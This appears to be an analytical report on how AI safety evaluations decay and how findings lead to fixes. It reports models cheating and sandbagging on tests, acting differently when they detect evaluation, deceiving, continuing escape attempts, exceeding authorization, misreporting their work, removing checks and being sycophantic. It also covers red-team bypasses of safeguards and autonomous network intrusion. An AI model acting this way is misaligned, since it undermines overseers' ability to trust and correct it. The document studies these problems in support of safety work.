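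Testing less often gives evaluators time for deeper tests, but the results age. With tests every six months, the latest result is on average three months old, even if testing takes no time. That is longer than the roughly seven weeks that a leading model stays at the top, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A test of 20 business days that started on a model's release would take four of those seven weeks. The result would still be useful after another model took the lead, because people would keep using the older one. But the new leader would be more capable, so its developer could not rely on that result under the "similarly safe" rule.

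## Why the tests themselves wear out

Repeating an old test on a new model gives an up-to-date result only if the test still works. An unchanged test can lose its value in four ways, which people often confuse.

Saturation means that the best models score so high on a test that their scores no longer distinguish them or show the upper limit of their ability. Leakage means that a model's training data includes test items or their answers, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. A faulty item marks right answers wrong or wrong answers right. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The effect on the score depends partly on what the test measures.

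| Cause | Test of a dangerous ability | Test of safe behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Ability beyond the hardest item doesn't register | Differences between good scores disappear |
| Leakage | The model looks more capable than it is | The model looks safer than it is |
| Faulty items | Error in either direction | Error in either direction |
| Evaluation awareness | The model may underperform on purpose and look less capable | The model may look safer or less safe |

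A developer that overestimates a danger may pay for safeguards it doesn't need, and one that underestimates a danger may release a model it would have held back with better evidence.

### When models outgrow a hacking test

Developers have often used low scores to argue that a model is safe to release. If it can't do something dangerous, they don't have to show that its safeguards would hold. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly this argument weakened in biology. Lab-Bench, a set of biology research questions, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access. Developers could no longer cite a low score as evidence that the model couldn't help make a weapon, although the high score didn't show that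 it could.

AISI tests models' cybersecurity skills on ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a range called The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May, AISI recorded 6 completions in 10 attempts.

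A safety evaluator could already learn a great deal from the first completion. At a success rate of 3 in 10, an attacker who can keep trying needs about three attempts on average, and at 6 in 10 fewer than two. Real attackers might not get that many, because failed attempts can set off alarms. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts.

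The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route to the goal. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the range went from too hard to too easy between one model and the next, without producing an intermediate score.

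By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 attempts show only that the success rate is probably above 78%, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. For 11 out of 11, the bound is 76%. These counts can't show which Astra model is the better attacker, but the models do differ in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

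The perfect scores don't mean either model could break into any company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulated company had automated defenses but no security staff. A faulty router setting also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines outside them.

A test with several levels of difficulty can last longer. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Goryachev's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026). The security firm Irregular gave the same two models its FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, and that neither model solved an Elite one. The labels are only a rough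 guide to difficulty, though, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

### How METR ran short of long tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the UK institute used 80%. To find it, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length:

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^β

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance.

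METR can estimate a model's horizon, *h*, only if the model solves some tasks and fails others, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. But only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer. Suppose β is 1 and the estimate rests on five tasks of exactly 16 hours each. A model that solves three of them has odds of 3 to 2, so its horizon is 24 hours. If it solves four, the odds are 4 to 1 and the horizon is 64 hours. If it solves all five, the horizon has no upper limit.

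METR's real estimates also use the shorter tasks, but tasks that a model almost always solves provide little information about the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may underestimate its ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

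Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite looks exhausted only because METR requires a 50% success rate. The model with a 64-hour horizon in the example above would have a horizon of 16 hours at 80% success and about 3.4 hours at 95%, well within the range of the existing tasks. This is a good answer for an employer who needs reliable work, but it is less reassuring about misuse because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

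METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these useful, so for now people still have to design the replacements for worn-out tests.

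METR has also tried a measure with no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. METR estimated that each 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labor, then looked for the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. These budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. The measure can show that a better model gained another fraction of a percent, while a pass-or-fail task would only record another pass. But it covers a single task so far, and METR considers its estimate of the human labor cost very uncertain.

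### Leaked answers and faulty items

If a model would solve a share *s* of a test's items by itself, and has memorized the answers to a share *L* of them, then its expected score is

score = *s* + *L*(1 − *s*)

If a model can solve 60% of a test's items and has memorized the answers to 20%, it will score 68%, assuming the leaked items are no harder or easier than the rest. On a fresh set of equally difficult items, it would score 60%. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Models can also score that high because the test has become too easy for them, so evaluators need fresh items to tell the two cases apart.

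Leakage is more dangerous in a test of refusals, because a model may have learned to refuse the published wording of a harmful request but not the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues found that even without leakage, rewording alone could raise the chance of a harmful answer from tiny to large.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. A program grades each solution by running tests on the repaired code. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

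The two flaws can reinforce each other. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the set, so if their tests accepted only the official repair, a skilled programmer who had never seen it would score at most about 84%. A model that remembered the official repair could score higher, because it would reproduce details that the problem didn't specify. A better score near the top of the scale might therefore reflect memory more than skill.

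Other faults raise scores because the test accepts bad work. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat on at least some of its tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A loophole that earlier models didn't find can therefore distort results once a more capable model finds it, even though the test hasn't changed.

### When a model recognizes the test

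Newer models are better at detecting signs of a test, such as inconsistent answers from simulated tools, synthetic data or an obstacle that looks planted. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. In OpenAI's measurements, models behaved worse when they detected a test, although many people expect the opposite.

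Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether models respect warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

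The models' guesses about what the test measured may explain the gap. They succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall, and in 61.3% of those where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. The success rate was only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), perhaps because they ignored a genuine warning after mistaking it for a planted instruction.

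Hsu and Arnesen tested this with an experiment. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or an incorrect purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This is stronger evidence than the guesses alone because the researchers controlled what they told the models about the test.

The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. But it was a poor guide to how often any one model would ignore a warning in practice.

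Awareness of being tested can also make a model look safer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line also hinted at what the test measured, which may be why it affected Fable 5.2 when OpenAI's bare announcement of a test had no effect on OpenAI's models.

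Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program, even though it had cheated in only about 10% of attempts on a benchmark built to tempt models into cheating. If that pattern holds, the benchmark mostly measured whether the model could recognize a trap.

OpenAI measured a rise in evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental run in 2025. That year OpenAI and Apollo Research also trained the model o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests, its rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautioned that greater evaluation awareness might have confounded the results. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese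 AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability to recognize tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In tests of dangerous abilities, the main worry is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk report that a model might do this on human instructions or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. Because recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's score, evaluators can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

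### Tests that adapt

One response is to keep changing the tests. Anthropic's November paper recommends asking new and varied questions and grading whole conversations. In its example, according to Business Standard, a user gradually disguises a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. As in Anthropic's Petri tool, a second model plays the user and reacts to the tested model's answers, so the conversation develops differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

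A conversation like this is hard to memorize, and it can reveal failures that a single prompt would miss. It is also harder to pass, since a model that gives a bad answer 2% of the time, independently at each turn, will fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations. In practice the risk probably rises as the simulated user adapts to the model's earlier answers.

Other methods generate the test material automatically. In a July 2025 talk, *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, Wong described a technique that creates new data to find weaknesses that no existing benchmark covers. He also presented a benchmark for attacks spread across many steps, which single-prompt tests almost never catch. He warned that as models improve, such tests will have to involve more dangerous material, which may shut out academic researchers.

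OpenAI gives auditor agents a large amount of computation to search for failures. The agents change a task, watch how the model responds and adjust their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI then validates the findings and builds fixed tests from them, which let it measure whether a repair worked. Like any other fixed tests, these can leak or become recognizable.

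Developers base tests on real use to make them harder for models to recognize. Anthropic has built scenarios from its own internal transcripts and set them in realistic infrastructure. OpenAI has models continue real, anonymized conversations while another model simulates the tools' responses, but an inconsistency in those responses can reveal that the setting is artificial. Making a test more realistic may therefore restore its value for only a model generation or two.

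Evaluators can limit leakage by keeping some test items private and replacing them regularly. But an outside group that sends private items through a developer's interface may expose them to the developer, so it also needs the developer to agree not to store them or train on them. Replacing items doesn't reduce saturation unless the new ones are harder.

### Losing the comparison with earlier scores

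Every change to a test makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. Suppose a model scores 80% on last year's test, and its successor scores 60% on this year's harder version. Evaluators can't tell from these scores whether ability went up or down, so they have to run the old model on the new test. If it scores 40%, they know the successor is better.

Replacing test items adds noise to the scores even when the new items are, on average, as hard as the old ones. If each round uses 100 items drawn at random from a large pool, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for a score near 50%, and about 7 for the difference between two rounds. A change of less than about 14 points could therefore easily be chance. Evaluators can reduce this noise by keeping some items in every edition, as makers of school exams do, and comparing models on those. But the shared items stay in use longest,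 so they are the most likely to leak.

This problem will soon affect Zero Energy. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the UK institute plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test models starting both inside and outside it. If a later model fails the new version, it might be a weaker attacker than GPT-6.2 Astra, or the network might be harder. Running each Astra model 12 times on the new version would help show which, and at the median costs above would cost about $7,200 in total. That is far less than five months of construction costs, but the institute would need OpenAI to keep supplying both models with their safeguards off.

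Comparisons over time can remain accurate despite some measurement errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out an error that grows with task length, which could arise if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

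Equal increases in the time horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As METR adds longer tasks, it will have to recheck how human time relates to difficulty.

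Even results on the same benchmark can be hard to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Of all the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. An evaluator who wants to link an old test to a new one therefore often can't rely on the published score and has to run the old test again.

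## How a finding leads to a change in the model, and where it gets stuck

Suppose an evaluator avoids all these problems and ends up with a sound, current result. The model still stays as it is until somebody changes it. For a finding to make a model safer, five things have to happen:

1. The finding reaches people who can act on it, in time for them to act.
2. Somebody works out the cause.
3. Somebody takes responsibility for a fix.
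4. The responsible team makes the fix.
5. A new test confirms that the fix worked.

A finding leads to a confirmed fix only if all five steps in this feedback loop succeed. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of findings would get that far (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is hypothetical, but a company could do fairly well at every step and still leave most findings unfixed.

A test result can arrive too late to affect the release decision. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The company can still repair a released product that runs on its own servers, but a fix that needs new training may have to wait for the next model. A report can also go to the wrong people, such as a research group with no say over the release. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving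 full audit reports to a company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators.

A test score is little help in finding out why a model failed. If a model misleads its user in 20% of test cases, the training data may lack examples of honest reporting, the rewards in training may have favored confident answers, or the test's own instructions may have encouraged the deception. Each cause needs a different fix, and the last requires changing the test instead of the model.

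It may be unclear who should fix a problem, because one behavior can depend on several teams, including those that train the model, build its filters and design the product. A team that takes it on may still decide that the fix would take too long or make the model less useful. After a fix, the company may never repeat the test, or it may repeat it with questions it used to train the model. A better score on those questions is weak evidence that the model behaves better elsewhere.

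### Tracing a fault in Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the checkpoint used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. It advised Anthropic not to deploy the checkpoint, even internally, although it didn't think the checkpoint was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card that May.

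The advice made clear what Anthropic shouldn't do, but not what it should fix. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", so the model might have deceived people because it had picked up bad aims in training, or because it did almost anything it was told. Anthropic's staff had seen similar behavior in their own tests and found that early checkpoints obeyed harmful system prompts even in extreme cases. The checkpoints almost always went along with prompts like one that set the model up as a medical advice app selling sham products.

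While looking into this, the team found it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with examples of harmful system prompts. It didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it had to change the training in several ways. On the tests with deceptive apps, the finished model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models had. Anthropic believes this fault explains most but not all of Apollo's results.

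Nobody ran Apollo's tests on the finished model before Anthropic published the card. Anthropic relied on its own automated audits, which included similar scenarios, and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange to hire Apollo, receive such a warning and not have Apollo test the final version, but thought companies that neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them were far worse. The criticism seems fair, because Anthropic's scenarios could have missed any part of Apollo's result that had another cause, and Apollo's tests would have allowed a direct comparison of the model before and after the fix.

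The card also describes what happened to several other findings:

| Finding | Anthropic's response | The released model |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoints repeated details from fictional scenarios in Anthropic's published research | Trained the model on a dataset aimed at this behavior | The behavior was largely gone |
| Once the model believed it had begun to escape from Anthropic's servers, it usually carried on | Added training against this very late | The behavior was largely still present |
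| The model took drastic steps on its own initiative, such as reporting an employer to the authorities | Advised customers to be careful with prompts that encourage initiative | It did this somewhat more readily than earlier models |
| A known way around refusals still worked | Relied on separate safeguards for the gravest risks | It worked about 25% of the time, as with earlier models |

Of these, the escape attempts are the clearest case of a response that came too late. Anthropic found that its ordinary training hardly discouraged the behavior, but by the time it added specific training, it could change little about the model. It released the model anyway because it trusted its security to stop an escape and because models rarely tried to escape unprompted. That reasoning is sound if the security is strong enough, but later models may be better at getting past it, so the argument needs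 checking again for each new model.

Anthropic traced the repeated fictional details to about 150,000 transcripts from one of its research papers, which had ended up in the pre-training data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Taking them out would have meant repeating pre-training, so Anthropic instead trained Opus 4 to answer the paper's prompts as an older, unaffected model would. As a result, Anthropic could no longer reliably use tests based on that paper to evaluate Opus 4. It also began adding a machine-readable marker to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can filter them out of training data.

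### Why some repairs take a day

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a much faster repair. In July 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing center, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the agent and later tested the released version. It found two new flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. It first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, then found a way to do so that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

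Flaws like these are easier to fix than a model's tendency to deceive, because engineers can locate and change the faulty software without retraining the model. They are also easier to retest. If an attack works half the time, the chance that it fails five times in a row is about 3% (0.5⁵), so five failures after a repair would be good evidence that the attack no longer works as often as it did. By contrast, if a model did something once in 1,000 runs, confirming that it no longer does so takes about 3,000 clean runs, by the rule of three. OpenAI's post doesn't describe a retest of this repair.

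OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute took longer. Starting in May 2025, the institute looked for ways around the safeguards that stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. It tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested again. The teams met about once a week until OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the problem, OpenAI changed the product's software, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers (the models that flag dangerous content) on the weak points. It also tested its monitoring on attacks the institute had discovered, to measure whether the monitoring was improving. OpenAI said that by the end, finding an attack that got past the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that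 an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

The arrangement helped with several of the usual obstacles. OpenAI's technical staff were in the meetings, so the findings reached people who could make the repairs. The institute could work out more easily which part had failed, because it could read the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and switch off individual safeguards. And because OpenAI hadn't tied the work to a single launch, the institute could keep testing as the safeguards changed. Companies later agreed, in 2026, to embedded assessments with a similar level of access.

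Most of these repairs changed the safeguards around the model without changing the model's own knowledge or behavior. They help against customers who want to misuse the model, since all their requests pass through the safeguards, but they would do nothing against someone who had stolen the weights.

This account comes from OpenAI itself, which says that "some" reports led to each kind of repair but not how many led to any repair at all. OpenAI also reports the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, which is useful but not an independent measurement. UK AISI referred readers to the posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the work. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, described the posts as accounts of concrete improvements that resulted from CAISI's research. So the government bodies support the general claim, but the details come from the companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening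 our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that both institutes had access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development.

### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

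Before the release, OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks. Automated tests of ability and behavior generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, the small group who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some thought it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.

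OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. The tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. The testers therefore had no test results to support their unease, while the results OpenAI did have were good. OpenAI decided to go ahead with the release because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

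The favorable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well on the A/B test, because the test also measured approval, partly with the same kind of ratings. The testers were the only check that didn't depend on what users liked or on a list of known problems.

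After releasing the update, OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly, before it fully understood the cause, because it still had an older version that worked. A company that discovers a fault in a brand-new model may have no equally capable version to go back to.

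A developer could treat testers' doubts as a reason to look further, without always stopping the release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't report how often testers had doubts about versions that turned out fine. If they often did, a veto would have held back many good updates. OpenAI could instead have spent a few days writing a test for whatever the testers disliked. A sycophancy test written that quickly might have been crude, but this update changed the model so much that the test might still have caught it.

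OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

About 17 months later, OpenAI did block a launch over a model's behavior. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. In internal tests, the model went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them, and it sometimes misreported what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

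Here the findings reached the people in charge of the release, who acted on them despite the awkward timing. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the announcement came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The decision is consistent with the promises OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, though a single case can't show that those promises caused it. The decision would have been harder for a company with nothing else to sell, but OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before.

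Withholding a model from release protects customers but doesn't fix the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants development to be safe whether or not a model is released, but that its standard is extremely high for models it gives to users. A model could therefore fail the standard for release and still be acceptable for some internal work.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6.1, on November 17. By then, after a short pause, it had resumed training its most capable systems without internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Cutting off the internet reduces the damage a model can do during training, but it doesn't teach the model to respect limits or report honestly. Bloomberg mentions the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 and the better slides and spreadsheets that GPT-6.2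 produces, but gives no new results on staying within authorization or on honest reporting. To show that it had fixed those faults, OpenAI would have to publish results for both versions on the same tests.

### Reporting a flaw without a contract

Apollo, CAISI and the UK institute all had agreements with the companies whose models they tested. But according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. A student, journalist or customer who finds a serious flaw this way may not know whom to tell, and no agreement obliges the company to answer.

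Software companies have long received reports of security flaws from strangers, and flaws like those in ChatGPT Agent can be reported the same way. The person reporting the flaw can describe the steps, and an engineer can repeat them and see the result. A model that encourages a user's delusions is harder to report. It may answer differently on the next attempt, there's no faulty line of code, and the company may disagree that the behavior is a fault. Even if the company agrees, the finder usually can't tell whether a later improvement came from the report or from an unrelated update.

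Outsiders also risk losing their access. To check whether a safeguard works, a tester has to ask for things the company forbids. OpenAI switched off its account-banning system while the UK institute did this. An independent researcher wouldn't have that protection, so the same requests would set off the same warnings, and the researcher might be banned or face a legal claim for breaking the terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that some developers' terms could also stop people from running ordinary benchmarks.

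Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", rules that would protect people who test models in good faith. Testers would have to follow established practices to be protected, so that a criminal couldn't escape punishment by claiming to do research. A safe harbor would make it safer to submit a report, but the company could still ignore the report. To make companies respond, the rule would also need to name a contact and set a deadline for a reply.

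The arrangements announced in 2026 mostly help evaluators whom the companies choose. On September 29, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The pledge doesn't give the public a way to report flaws. Very common flaws may not need a reporting channel, because enough people complain that the company notices, as happened with the GPT-4o update. A channel is more important for a rare and serious flaw that only one person has found.

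### What companies and evaluators gain

Even when a finding reaches the right people, they may have reasons not to act on it. To fix a fault late, the company has to retrain the model, test it again and postpone the launch, while a competitor may release its own model. The benefit is less certain, because the accident that the fix prevents might never have happened, and might have hurt other people more than the company. Jain acknowledged that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". The company has more reason to act once a fault becomes public, because it then loses users or reputation by leaving the fault alone.

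Outside evaluators could create some of that pressure by publishing their findings before release, but they often aren't free to. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that involve private information. The public then can't tell whether a bad result was softened or withheld. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

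Confidentiality has its uses, though. If the UK institute had published its attacks before OpenAI repaired the safeguards, it would have helped the people the safeguards were meant to stop. OpenAI would also have been less likely to share its prototypes and internal policies. These reasons justify delaying publication until the company has had time to fix the problem, but not keeping a finding secret indefinitely, especially if the company has decided not to fix it. Some evaluators already publish their full reports on their own websites.

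Publicity creates a different incentive. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when o1 was a leading OpenAI model, that alarming results bring evaluators attention and also make the developer's product look powerful. A model that appears able to plan and scheme supports the developer's claim to be close to human-level AI. News coverage also does little to distinguish a behavior that occurs in 1% of tests from one that occurs in 50%, although the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to fix it. A developer may therefore gain more from publishing a frightening result than from removing the behavior.

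Leicht also explains why a result can convince one side but not the other. People who already worry about scheming see proof that the model can scheme, while skeptics point out that the testers set it up to do so. Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4 can be read either way. Anthropic noted their artificial details and extreme instructions, but still considered the rise in deception since its previous model highly concerning. The company resolved the ambiguity by looking for a cause. When nobody looks for one, each side can keep its interpretation and the model stays the same.

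He worries most that people will get used to alarming results that have no consequences. If evaluators express concern about a model, the company releases it anyway and no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can cite the episode as a reason to ignore the next warning. He suggests that evaluations end with a concrete recommendation, anywhere from no release to release without limits, and make clear whether the concern is about the current model or about where the technology is heading. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 was this specific, so readers of the system card could compare it with what Anthropic did. But a recommendation is harder to give after a few days of testing, and companies may stop inviting an evaluator that often advises against release.

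Leicht offers an argument but no measurements, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit that argument well. OpenAI gave up a planned launch after a result suggested that its new model was more deceptive. But OpenAI had found the problem in its own tests and chose how to announce it. It is harder to know what a company would do with the same finding from an outsider whose report it could keep private.

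### How often findings lead to fixes

The best available figure is still Casper and colleagues' count, in which 154 of 179 outside findings (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response. It supports the claim that results often lead to no visible change, but it leaves out any fixes that companies made without announcing them.

Even if all 25 findings with a public response led to a fix, companies must also have quietly fixed at least 65 of the other 154, or 42%, for a majority of the 179 to have been fixed. That is possible. OpenAI didn't publicly describe its repairs for the UK institute until September 2025, after months of work, and even then it didn't list them one by one. But some of the 25 public responses may have been only explanations or promises, which would raise the number of quiet fixes needed. A fix also counts as confirmed only if somebody tested it afterward.

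The individual cases can't settle the question, because the companies chose which successes and failures to describe. The public knows about the testers' doubts over GPT-4o and the late training on Claude Opus 4 only because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. A company that publishes less may look better even if it fixes fewer problems.

It is therefore fair to say that companies often don't respond publicly to what evaluators find, but it is unproven that they often fail to fix the problems. Once it was safe, companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing what happened to each outside finding and the result of the retest.

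## Why developers cannot simply train models to pass the tests

Training a model on a test it failed will usually raise its score, and may improve its behavior elsewhere. But the more a developer uses a test to decide what to fix, the less the developer learns when the model passes it.

### How a held-out test loses its value

A held-out test is one that developers keep out of training and development, so that passing it remains evidence. Suppose such a test has *n* items, drawn at random from the cases that matter, and somebody uses it to answer *k* questions, such as how well each of *k* models performs. If they choose all the questions before seeing any answers, the largest error grows roughly like

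√(log *k* / *n*)

If each question depends on the answers to earlier ones, the error can grow like

√(*k* / *n*)

Going from 10 questions to 1,000 multiplies the first error by about 1.7 and the second by 10.

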